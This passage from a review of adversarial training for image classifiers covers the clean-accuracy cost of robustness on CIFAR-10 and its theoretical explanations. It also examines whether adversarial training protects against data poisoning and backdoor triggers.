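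Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a model that misclassifies more than a third of ordinary images has a robust accuracy below two thirds.

A more recent experiment shows a similar pattern with a stronger training method. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) trained PreActResNet-18 with ReBAT, a 2023 method designed to prevent robust overfitting. They ran it once at 8/255 throughout and once with the radius raised to 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through training. The larger radius lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 only from 50.72% to 50.91% under AutoAttack, a demanding standard test.

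Those figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. The tradeoff is slightly better at the end of training, where the larger radius lowers clean accuracy by 3.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4. Wang and Liu also tried the larger radius with their own method, which lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.25. They advise against using the larger radius by default.

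### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The larger radius appeared to help more under 20-step PGD, where robust accuracy rose by 1.0 point, than under AutoAttack, where it rose by 0.2. Weaker attacks overstate robustness by different amounts for different models. In *Make Some Noise*, N-FGSM models trained at 8/255 had robust accuracy of 48.1% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, and 44.4% under AutoAttack. At 16/255, the two figures were 27.7% and 19.0%.

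AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Three follow gradients. The fourth is a random search that needs only the model's outputs, so it can work even where the gradients are useless. None of the attacks needs tuning for a particular model, which removes one common cause of weak tests.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts which models may enter, to keep out defences that block gradient attacks without making the model more robust. For CIFAR-10, it has one ranking for L-infinity attacks of 8/255 and another for L2 attacks of 0.5, so it provides no comparable record for L-infinity attacks of 4/255 or 16/255.

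### The best models as of July 2026

RobustBench lists the clean accuracy of each robust model, but not what the same network would achieve with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 98 CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 ranking, published from 2018 to 2024. Their clean accuracy averages 87.49%, which is 7.59 points below that of ordinary models with matching architectures and 12.01 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model on record. Their robust accuracy averages 53.44%.

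The 7.59-point gap is an approximation. Bunzel matched 96 of the 98 models to ordinarily trained ones, but only 41 to a model with exactly the same architecture, and for those the average gap is 7.92 points. For the others he used a related network. For example, he compared the very large WideResNet-70-16 with a smaller network that scores 95.34%, which is less than the 96.0% of WideResNet-28-10, another smaller network. If WideResNet-70-16 would score higher than its stand-in with ordinary training, the true loss of accuracy is larger than the comparison suggests.

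Extra training data also complicates the comparison. About a quarter of the 98 models used it, while the matched accuracies come from published results for ordinary networks. The extra data may have offset some of the accuracy these models lost through adversarial training. The gap combines both effects, so it doesn't isolate the accuracy a defender would lose from adversarial training alone.

The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the task. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes, the average gap to a matched model is 17.47 points at the same radius.

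The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. MeanSparse is a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. The model's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, and it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The ten most robust models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, so highly robust models now often have high clean accuracy too, but raising the radius for any one of them would still probably lower its accuracy.

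A model from 2025 does better on clean images and almost as well under attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. The model is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and learns how they relate to one another. Bunzel's comparison doesn't include it because the newest RobustBench model at the time was from 2024.

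### Where the improvement came from

Better training methods alone have done little for the clean accuracy of small networks. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve methods for training PreActResNet-18 at 8/255 without extra images. PGD training with weight averaging, a 2018 technique that averages the parameters from many points in training, gives 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy. The paper's new method gives 82.76% and 51.65%. Some of the other methods reach higher clean accuracy, but the one with the highest, 85.50%, has only 37.20% robust accuracy.

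Generated images have made a much larger difference. Wu and colleagues trained a mid-sized vision transformer at 8/255 on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 images and generated ones. The generated images came from a pool of 50 million made by a diffusion model, which learns to produce new pictures resembling its training data. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, which gives somewhat higher figures than AutoAttack would.

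| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 20% | 91.28 | 66.73 |
| 50% | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 90% | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 100% | 94.41 | 73.56 |

The training radius was the same in every row, yet clean accuracy rose by 17 points. The model trained without real images did as well as any other on clean test images. This suggests that much of the accuracy lost at 8/255 comes from having too few training images, at least for this kind of network.

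But vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so the table probably overstates the benefit for other networks. For WideResNet-28-10, Wang and colleagues report 87.49% clean and 50.96% robust accuracy with plain adversarial training and no extra images. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result of 92.44% and 67.31% for the same network with generated images. The second model's clean accuracy is about 5 points higher and its robust accuracy about 16 points higher, but it also used a different loss (TRADES) and was trained for far longer.

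Using a larger network and training for longer added less once generated images were plentiful. The mid-sized transformer reached 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes. A larger one reached 94.75% and 72.17%, also after 2,000 passes, and training the mid-sized one for 6,000 passes gave 94.92% and 72.52%. The record figures of 95.76% and 74.97% required training the larger network for 10,000 passes.

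With this much data, increasing the penalty in the loss also stopped improving robustness early. Wu and colleagues varied the weight that TRADES puts on changes of prediction. As the weight rose from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with a weight of 3 and then declined to 70.69%. In the original TRADES experiments, which Zhang and colleagues ran using only CIFAR-10 images for training, a higher weight still raised robust accuracy by several points.

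A defender facing poisoned data can't assume the same gains from generated images. The diffusion model also learns from images, and if some of them contain a trigger or a poison perturbation, it may reproduce the trigger or perturbation in its output. The defender would need a generator trained on data the attacker couldn't tamper with, or a way to check the generated images.

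## Why robustness to small perturbations can cost accuracy

All 96 of the robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel matched to ordinary networks had lower clean accuracy than their match, though the closest trailed by only 0.11 points. Such a regular pattern suggests that the loss may be inherent in robustness, meaning that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. But such a classifier may exist, and either 50,000 training images are too few to learn it from or current training methods fail to find it. In that case, more data or better methods could reduce the loss. If no such classifier exists, a defender can only decide how much accuracy to give up.

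### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument that no such classifier exists comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed an artificial task in which the conflict is provable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
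- x₂ to x_{d+1} each come from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, the first feature alone gives 95% accuracy. Each weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time, but their average has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

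Now suppose an adversary can shift every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.2. This can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.1y to −0.1y, its value for the opposite class. The sign of the average then matches the label only about 0.1% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 can't change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

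p/(1 − p) · δ

against an L-infinity adversary with ε ≥ 2η. With p = 0.95, the factor in front of δ is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% standard accuracy the limit is 76%. At 95% it is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using the first feature alone.

The factor of 19 comes from examples in which the features disagree. In 5% of clean examples, the first feature points to the wrong class while the weak features point to the right one. A classifier that makes errors on only 1% of all examples must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong class, while the first feature is still right in 95% of examples. The classifier cannot distinguish these attacked examples from the clean ones in which the features disagree, so it again follows the weak features at least four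 fifths of the time and is wrong. It can get at most one fifth of the 95% right, which is 19%.

The theorem holds even with unlimited data, but it relies on the assumption that the classes overlap once the adversary has acted. A shifted example of one class can be indistinguishable from a genuine example of the other, and the one feature the adversary cannot change is sometimes wrong. If that feature were always right (p = 1), it would give perfect accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge they implicitly assumed that no classifier for this task is both robust and very accurate.

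*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer, where the classes are also overlapping normal distributions. Adversarial training with any ε above zero lowers standard accuracy except in one special case, however much data there is. Neither theorem applies to photographs unless their classes overlap in a similar way.

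### Fragile features in real images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked in real images for a counterpart of the weak features. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust, or fragile, if an allowed perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation.

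Their main experiment separates fragile features from everything a person would recognise. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a random class and searched for a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then labelled the perturbed image with that class. For example, an image of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat" in the new training set, though a person would still see a dog.

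They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations were almost the only link between the training images and their labels, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real cats. In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify the test images. The network still scored 43.7%.

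Adversarial training stops a network from relying on fragile features, so the network loses whatever accuracy they contributed. This plausibly explains the loss, but it doesn't prove that the loss is unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar artificial task in which ordinary training picks up fragile features even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and robust training finds that classifier.

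*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) revises this account, arguing that some adversarial examples don't use features of the data at all. The researchers attacked one network and tested the same images on four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If the others also change their outputs, the perturbation probably uses a feature that all of them learned. If they don't, it exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug. At a perturbation radius of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had little effect on the others. At the usual radius of 8/255, only 0.2% did, so the original account holds up well there for ordinary networks.

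Bugs don't contribute to clean accuracy, so removing them should not lower it. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that perturbs the network's parameters instead of the images, removed many of them. An earlier study had found that this method gives some robustness to very small perturbations without lowering clean accuracy.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 42.2% robust accuracy against perturbations of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), among other papers, had reported this drop and suggested that robust features alone don't make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found instead that the network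 had learned fragile features again from the rebuilt images. Fragility depends partly on how a network processes an image, so a defender can't remove it just by cleaning the data.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different cause. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons, which is called superposition. Features that share neurons interfere with one another. This interference is small on ordinary images, but an adversary can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up. In small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

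Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause, the trade-off is unavoidable, because a network with less superposition can represent fewer features. But a larger network might make up for the lost capacity. This is consistent with the experiments of Weng and colleagues, where adversarial training reduced accuracy less in their larger network than in their smaller one. The evidence from real networks is still indirect, because Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition in ResNet-18 only through a proxy and could not change it directly to observe the effect on robustness.

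Fragile features can also lower clean accuracy. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the robust network was right on 4.3%, so the robust network was 5.7 points less accurate overall. When the researchers filtered out fine detail from the images that only the robust network had classified correctly, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. But many of these images may have been borderline cases, since cropping 2% off the edges moved about a third of them out of the group and a similar number of others in.

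### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether image classes overlap. For every CIFAR-10 training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The closest pair was 0.212 apart in the L-infinity norm on a 0 to 1 pixel scale, or about 54 levels out of 255. The closest test image was 0.220 from a training image of another class. At the usual ε of 0.031, an adversary who changed both images in the closest pair could bring them no closer than 0.15.

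They prove that such a separation is enough for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. A genuine image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an adversary shifts it by less than r, it stays within r of its own class and more than r from the others, so the prediction remains correct. For CIFAR-10, the measured distances would allow an r of 0.106, or about 27/255. By this argument, even a training radius of 16/255 needn't reduce accuracy, although the measured losses are largest at that radius.

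Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. They argue that Tsipras and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to separated classes because it relies on a noisy first feature and on normal distributions, which extend without limit and so always overlap.

This argument is weakest where it generalises from a sample to all possible images. The classifier in the proof requires the full set of images that could belong to each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only existing images, but they expect close pairs from different classes to be too rare to matter much.

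Separation between classes in a sample is weak evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists for new images. The L-infinity distance between two images is their largest difference at any pixel, and two different photographs nearly always differ a lot at some pixel, even if both show dogs. Data from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues would also be well separated. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 900 weak features, the closest pair from opposite classes would typically be about 3 apart, or some 16 times the adversary's ε of 0.2. Yet their theorem rules out a classifier that is both very accurate and robust on new examples from this task. The measurements therefore show only that an accurate and robust classifier exists for the images in the dataset.

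Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers usually choose perturbations too small for people to notice, so a person is an example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, replying that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision shows that good accuracy and robustness can go together, but it doesn't settle whether a robust classifier can fully match an ordinary network's accuracy.

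### What a limited number of images can teach

Adversarial training can lower accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists and every added example has the correct label. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with linear regression. In a small case based on their example, the correct answer always equals the first of two inputs, and the second is irrelevant but has ten times the variance. The existing training data contain no information about either input. A standard method picks the smallest weights that fit the data, which are both 0. If the first input has variance 1, the average squared error is 1.

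If we then add one correct example, in which both inputs and the answer are 1, the smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight has moved closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0, and its error counts ten times as much. The average squared error rises to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. A second, different example would set both weights to their correct values, so the harm comes from having too few examples to determine all the weights. Adversarial training also adds constraints around each training image, and with too few images the model may satisfy them in a way that makes its predictions worse elsewhere.

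On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues, measuring perturbations with the L2 norm, had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it only as the training set grew. Both findings may be part of the same relationship between the gap and the amount of data. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the gap first widens with more data and then closes.

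Unlabelled images can help too. In robust self-training, the defender first trains an ordinary network on the labelled images and uses it to label a much larger unlabelled set. The defender then trains a second network adversarially on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this method never increases the standard error in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, a WideResNet-28-10 and a training radius of 8/255.

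| Training method | Extra images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The extra images raised the robust network's clean accuracy by 4.5 points. They also helped the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The half a million images narrowed the gap from 7.9 points to 4.6, a reduction of about two fifths.

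Results on training images also point to a shortage of data. When Yang and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack, but only 43.5% of test images. The network was large enough to fit the training set robustly, but much of that robustness didn't carry over to new images. Wu and colleagues' large gains from generated images, at an unchanged training radius, fit the same explanation.

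The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation the network is trained to resist. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width. Its accuracy on rotated and shifted images rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### What current training misses

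If a change in the training method improves both accuracy and robustness on the same data, the old method did not produce the best available classifier. Yang and colleagues achieved this by adding dropout, an established technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. With TRADES at a weight of 6, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. With plain adversarial training on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 3.7. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4.

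More recently, in *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues studied images that a network classified correctly but that an attack of less than 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. They reduced the training perturbation for these borderline images from 8/255 to 0.8/255 or to zero. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitably small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation for the other images made the network much less robust. The full perturbation that standard adversarial training applies to borderline images thus seems to reduce clean accuracy somewhat while adding almost no robustness.

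Wang and Liu found that after adversarial training, a network's outputs changed less on images where an attack still succeeded than on images where it failed. They infer that training puts too much weight on keeping the outputs constant on hard images, and too little on moving the decision boundary away from them. Their method instead encourages the outputs to change steadily as the perturbation grows. The measurement is suggestive, but an image near the boundary needs only a small change in output to cross it, regardless of why the boundary is there.

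Fine-tuning experiments give clearer evidence that standard training misses better solutions. Wang and colleagues tested a sparse fine-tuning method, which updates only the parameters that matter most for robustness, on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. Updating 3.6% of the parameters gave higher robust accuracy under each of four attacks than updating all of them, even though full fine-tuning could in principle have reached the same solution.

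So far, new training methods have narrowed the gap less than extra data has. The final method in *Robust Alignment* had slightly higher robust accuracy than PGD training with weight averaging, but slightly lower clean accuracy. Robust self-training, which uses extra data, clearly improved both over plain adversarial training, though on a larger network. MixedNUTS instead combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. It has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison at 8/255, but is still 4.27 points below the best ordinary model.

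## Whether robustness within epsilon protects against a small trigger

A defender who gives up several points of clean accuracy for adversarial training needs a reason to expect protection against backdoors in return. The usual argument has three premises:

1. The trigger changes no pixel value by more than ε.
2. The trained model keeps its prediction under any change of that size.
3. This still holds when an attacker has poisoned the training data.

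If all three are true, adding the trigger to a picture can't change the model's answer. The reasoning is valid, but many triggers are larger than ε, robust models keep their prediction on only some pictures, and poisoned data can reduce the number of such pictures further.

### The size of the trigger

A visible patch does not satisfy the first premise, because it changes some pixel values by far more than ε. Robustness within 8/255 therefore guarantees nothing about how the model classifies the patched image.

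A defender also cannot infer the size of the trigger used at test time from the training data. Turner and colleagues trained with a faint pattern and attacked with a full-strength version of it. The argument therefore covers only attackers with some reason to stay within ε at test time, for example because a person or a filter will check the images.

### The share of pictures that are robust

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation bound of 8/255. The model had 82.17% clean accuracy and 46.99% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For about 35 of every 100 test images, it classified the original correctly but misclassified a version changed within the bound.

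Robust accuracy still limits what a small trigger can do. If a trigger within ε sends a picture to the wrong class, that picture isn't robust. Leaving out pictures that already belong to the target class, this gives:

attack success rate ≤ 100% − robust accuracy

With a robust accuracy of 47%, the model could misclassify up to about 53% of inputs carrying a trigger within epsilon. The true ceiling may be higher, since AutoAttack can miss perturbations that cause errors.

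A trigger pattern that the model has never seen should be much less effective than AutoAttack. AutoAttack computes a separate perturbation for each picture and succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, whereas a trigger must use a single pattern to push every picture into the same class. But a backdoor attacker can teach the model that pattern during training.

### What the search can erase

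Suppose the attacker adds a faint pattern to some pictures of frogs, raising certain pixel values by *a* levels, and labels these pictures "bird". The search for the worst perturbation can work against the backdoor in two ways. It can subtract up to ε levels of the pattern from a poisoned picture, so the model has to answer "bird" with less of the pattern present. It can also add up to ε levels of the pattern to a clean picture of a frog. Once the model starts to associate the pattern with birds, adding it raises the loss, so the search tends to find this perturbation, and training then pushes the model to answer "frog" anyway.

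How well this works depends on the strength of the pattern. With a training radius of 8 levels:

| Pattern strength | Most that the search can add to a clean frog | Least that the search can leave on a poisoned frog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 levels | 8 | 0 | Clean frogs teach the model to ignore the full trigger |
| 12 levels | 8 | 4 | The labels conflict between 4 and 8 levels |
| 20 levels | 8 | 12 | No conflict |

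If the pattern's strength is 20 levels, a model can satisfy every constraint of adversarial training by answering "frog" when the pattern is below 10 levels and "bird" when it is above. In general, the conflict disappears once the pattern's strength is more than twice the training radius. The pattern is then a robust feature, and adversarial training does not penalise the model for using it. Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training can even strengthen some backdoors.

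The conflict is less strict than this sketch suggests. The clean and poisoned frogs are different pictures, and a large network may memorise which is which. With a clean-label poison, subtracting the pattern from a poisoned bird leaves a correctly labelled bird, so only the clean pictures of other classes discourage the network from learning the trigger.

There is some direct evidence that the search can erase a faint pattern. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, studied error-minimising noise, a poison that makes each training picture so easy to classify that an ordinary network learns little from the picture's real content. Under adversarial training, the search raised the loss on these pictures again, and the network learned from their real content.

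### Poison that weakens robustness

Poisoned data can also weaken the robustness that adversarial training provides. Tao and colleagues changed every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8/255 to strengthen its fragile features. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained at 8/255 on these images had 88.07% clean accuracy, up from 82.17%, but only 35.44% robust accuracy, down from 46.99%. A defender who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the drop in robustness, which raised the maximum success rate of a small trigger from 53% to 65%.

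Tao and colleagues explain this with a variant of Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, in which each weak feature has a mean of η in the direction of the correct class. The attacker raises that mean to η + ε in the training data. The search during adversarial training can only lower it back to η, so the feature still points to the correct class and the classifier keeps using it. At test time the mean starts at η, and a shift of ε = 2η reverses it. Only a training radius of at least ε + η removes the reliance on weak features.

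If poisoning changes each picture by at most ε, adversarial training with a radius of 2ε is enough to restore the usual link between training and robustness for any data. The box of radius 2ε around a poisoned picture contains every picture within ε of the original, so a low worst-case loss in that box implies a low worst-case loss within ε of the original. On CIFAR-10, the best radius for plain adversarial training was 14/255, which gave 80.00% clean accuracy and 48.63% robust accuracy.

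The attack is much weaker when most of the data is clean. When 80% of the images were clean, robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% without poison. Backdoor attacks often poison only a few per cent of the images or less, so they are unlikely to reduce overall robustness in this way. They may still reduce robustness to one particular pattern, which these experiments didn't measure.

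### When the box contains the original picture

A separate argument concerns the poison perturbation instead of the trigger. If the attacker changed a training picture by no more than the training radius, the original picture lies inside the box that adversarial training searches. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) turned this observation into a theorem in *Better Safe Than Sorry*.

Let x be the original picture, x̂ the poisoned version and y the correct label. If the poison bound is no larger than the training radius ε, then x is one of the pictures that the search may choose, and so:

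L(x, y, θ) ≤ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x̂ + δ, y, θ)

Averaging over all pictures gives the theorem:

ordinary loss on the original data ≤ worst-case loss on the poisoned data

The defender can't measure the left side, because the original data are gone, but adversarial training reduces the right side. The theorem holds for any classifier, any data distribution and any way of choosing the poison, as long as three conditions hold:

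- The attacker leaves the labels unchanged.
- The defender's radius is at least as large as the attacker's bound, in the same norm.
- The poisoned data behave like a distribution from which the defender draws examples in random order. An attack that exploits the order of the examples is outside the theorem.

The bound can be loose. If a model is wrong somewhere in the box for half of the poisoned images, the theorem guarantees only 50% clean accuracy. The theorem also assumes the true maximum of the loss, whereas PGD finds a local one. Low loss on the training images also has to carry over to new ones.

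In the experiments, clean accuracy was far above what such a bound would guarantee. Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on six kinds of poison, each applied to the whole CIFAR-10 training set. Ordinary training gave between 9.4% and 61.4% clean accuracy. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave between 82.8% and 86.7%, close to the 85.2% it reached on clean data. For one poison, which added the same faint random pattern to every picture of a class, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 10.1% to 84.6%, whereas training with random noise raised it only to 27.6%.

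That pattern resembles a trigger, but the researchers tested the model only on clean pictures, and the theorem covers only clean pictures too. The theorem is about poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, which a backdoor attacker tries to avoid. A classifier could have low loss everywhere in the boxes around the training pictures and still classify every bird with a patch as a dog, as in the Hidden Trigger attack, because a picture with a patch lies outside all of those boxes.

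Keeping the original inside the box may still hinder such an attack, because the poison works by changing what the model learns from a picture, and adversarial training makes the model treat the poisoned and original versions alike. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

### A poison of 16/255 and a radius of 4/255

Souri and colleagues tested adversarial training at 4/255 against poison with a bound of 16/255, so the condition on the radius fails. Suppose the attacker raises a pixel value from 120 to 136. The search can only reach values from 132 to 140, so it undoes at most a quarter of the change. Adversarial training then limits the loss on a picture that still has three quarters of the poison, and the theorem gives no limit for the original picture.

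Adversarial training can work when its radius is smaller than the poison bound, but a radius one quarter of the bound has failed in experiments. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, poisoned all of CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise at 8/255 and varied the training radius. They used no data augmentation, which probably lowered all their figures.

| Training radius | Share of the poison bound | Clean accuracy (%) |
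|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 10.09 |
| 2/255 | 1/4 | 10.13 |
| 3/255 | 3/8 | 18.64 |
| 4/255 | 1/2 | 69.92 |
| 6/255 | 3/4 | 76.53 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 72.13 |
| 16/255 | 2 | 61.70 |

Adversarial training had no effect when its radius was a quarter of the poison bound. A radius of half the bound recovered most of the accuracy, and increasing it beyond three quarters only made the model less accurate.

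Zhu and colleagues also prove that the gap between the poison bound and the training radius matters. If a poison of size s makes a dataset linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can sort it perfectly, then some poison of size s + ε does the same for every picture within ε of the poisoned ones. Adversarial training at radius ε therefore can't undo the separability, and networks tend to learn such easy patterns first and may neglect the rest. On CIFAR-10, adding a random pattern for each class at 8/255 let a linear classifier sort 49,963 of the 50,000 training images correctly. An attacker with a bound of 16/255 facing a training radius of 4/255 has 12/255 to spare, which is more than the 8/255 used for those patterns.

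A second theorem guarantees that a poison four times as large as the training radius can survive, but only if the images have enough pixels for that radius. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that condition requires a training radius of roughly 48/255. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the failure at a quarter of the poison bound, which is an experimental result. The experiments poisoned every image to ruin the model, so they don't show how a backdoor that poisons 1% of the images would fare.

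### Poisons that survive adversarial training

Several researchers have looked for poisons that adversarial training can't defend against. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) kept the correct label on each CIFAR-10 training image but changed the image by up to 8/255 so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class. A network trained on dog images with added cat features, for example, then classified clean cat images as dogs. Ordinary training on one version of this poison gave 6.25% clean accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing.

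Adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01% against a version of the poison that always pushed a given class towards the same wrong class. The next best of the seven defences tested reached only 24.61%. This mostly supports the argument from containment. Fowl and colleagues object to the loss of accuracy, since the same network reached 94.56% with ordinary training on clean data. They also cite a ResNet-50 on ImageNet whose accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training, even without poison.

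ADVIN, an attack by Wang and colleagues, defeats adversarial training at the usual radius of 8/255. The attacker adversarially trains a surrogate model and uses it to add robust features of another class to each picture, with the same wrong class used for all pictures of a given class. The victim model learns to use those features as evidence for the label, and then misclassifies clean pictures. The poison bound is 32/255, four times the training radius.

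| Training radius | Clean accuracy without poison (%) | Clean accuracy with ADVIN (%) | Robust accuracy with ADVIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90.17 | 22.16 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 85.14 | 56.52 | 0.57 |
| 16/255 | 67.94 | 67.36 | 44.25 |
| 32/255 | 34.50 | 32.53 | 27.83 |

The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a radius of at least 32/255 here. As in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, a radius of half the poison bound was enough to restore nearly all the accuracy lost to the poison. But at 16/255, the defence itself reduces clean accuracy to 67%. ADVIN also has to poison almost all the images. When a fifth of them were clean, accuracy at a radius of 8/255 was 80.57%.

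*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents EntF, a more serious challenge because it harms adversarially trained models even when the training radius is at least as large as the poison bound. EntF makes the classes overlap inside the network, either by pushing each picture away from the centre of its own class or by pulling it towards the centre of the nearest other class (*A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, 2025). When Zhu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 73.61% clean accuracy, compared with 81% to 86% on seven other poisons. Accuracy without any defence was 83.10%, so adversarial training lowered accuracy in this test.

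EntF is also compatible with the theorem. The theorem bounds the clean loss by the worst-case loss on the poisoned data, but it doesn't guarantee that training can make that loss small. Images that overlap with another class keep it high, so the bound becomes too weak to be useful.

### A proof for a simplified model

The theorem of Tao and colleagues doesn't cover backdoors, but Granziol proves results about them for kernel ridge regression. This method predicts a value for a new picture from its similarity to each training picture:

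f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · k(x, xᵢ)

Here k measures similarity, and the weights αᵢ come from fitting the labels with a penalty of strength λ that keeps the fit smooth. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like such a model.

Suppose the attacker adds m nearly identical poisoned examples at a point ζ with the false label y_t. If other training pictures have little influence near the trigger, the poison changes the prediction for a triggered picture x₀ by:

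Δf(x₀) = k(x₀, ζ) · y_t · m / (nλ + k(ζ, ζ) · m)

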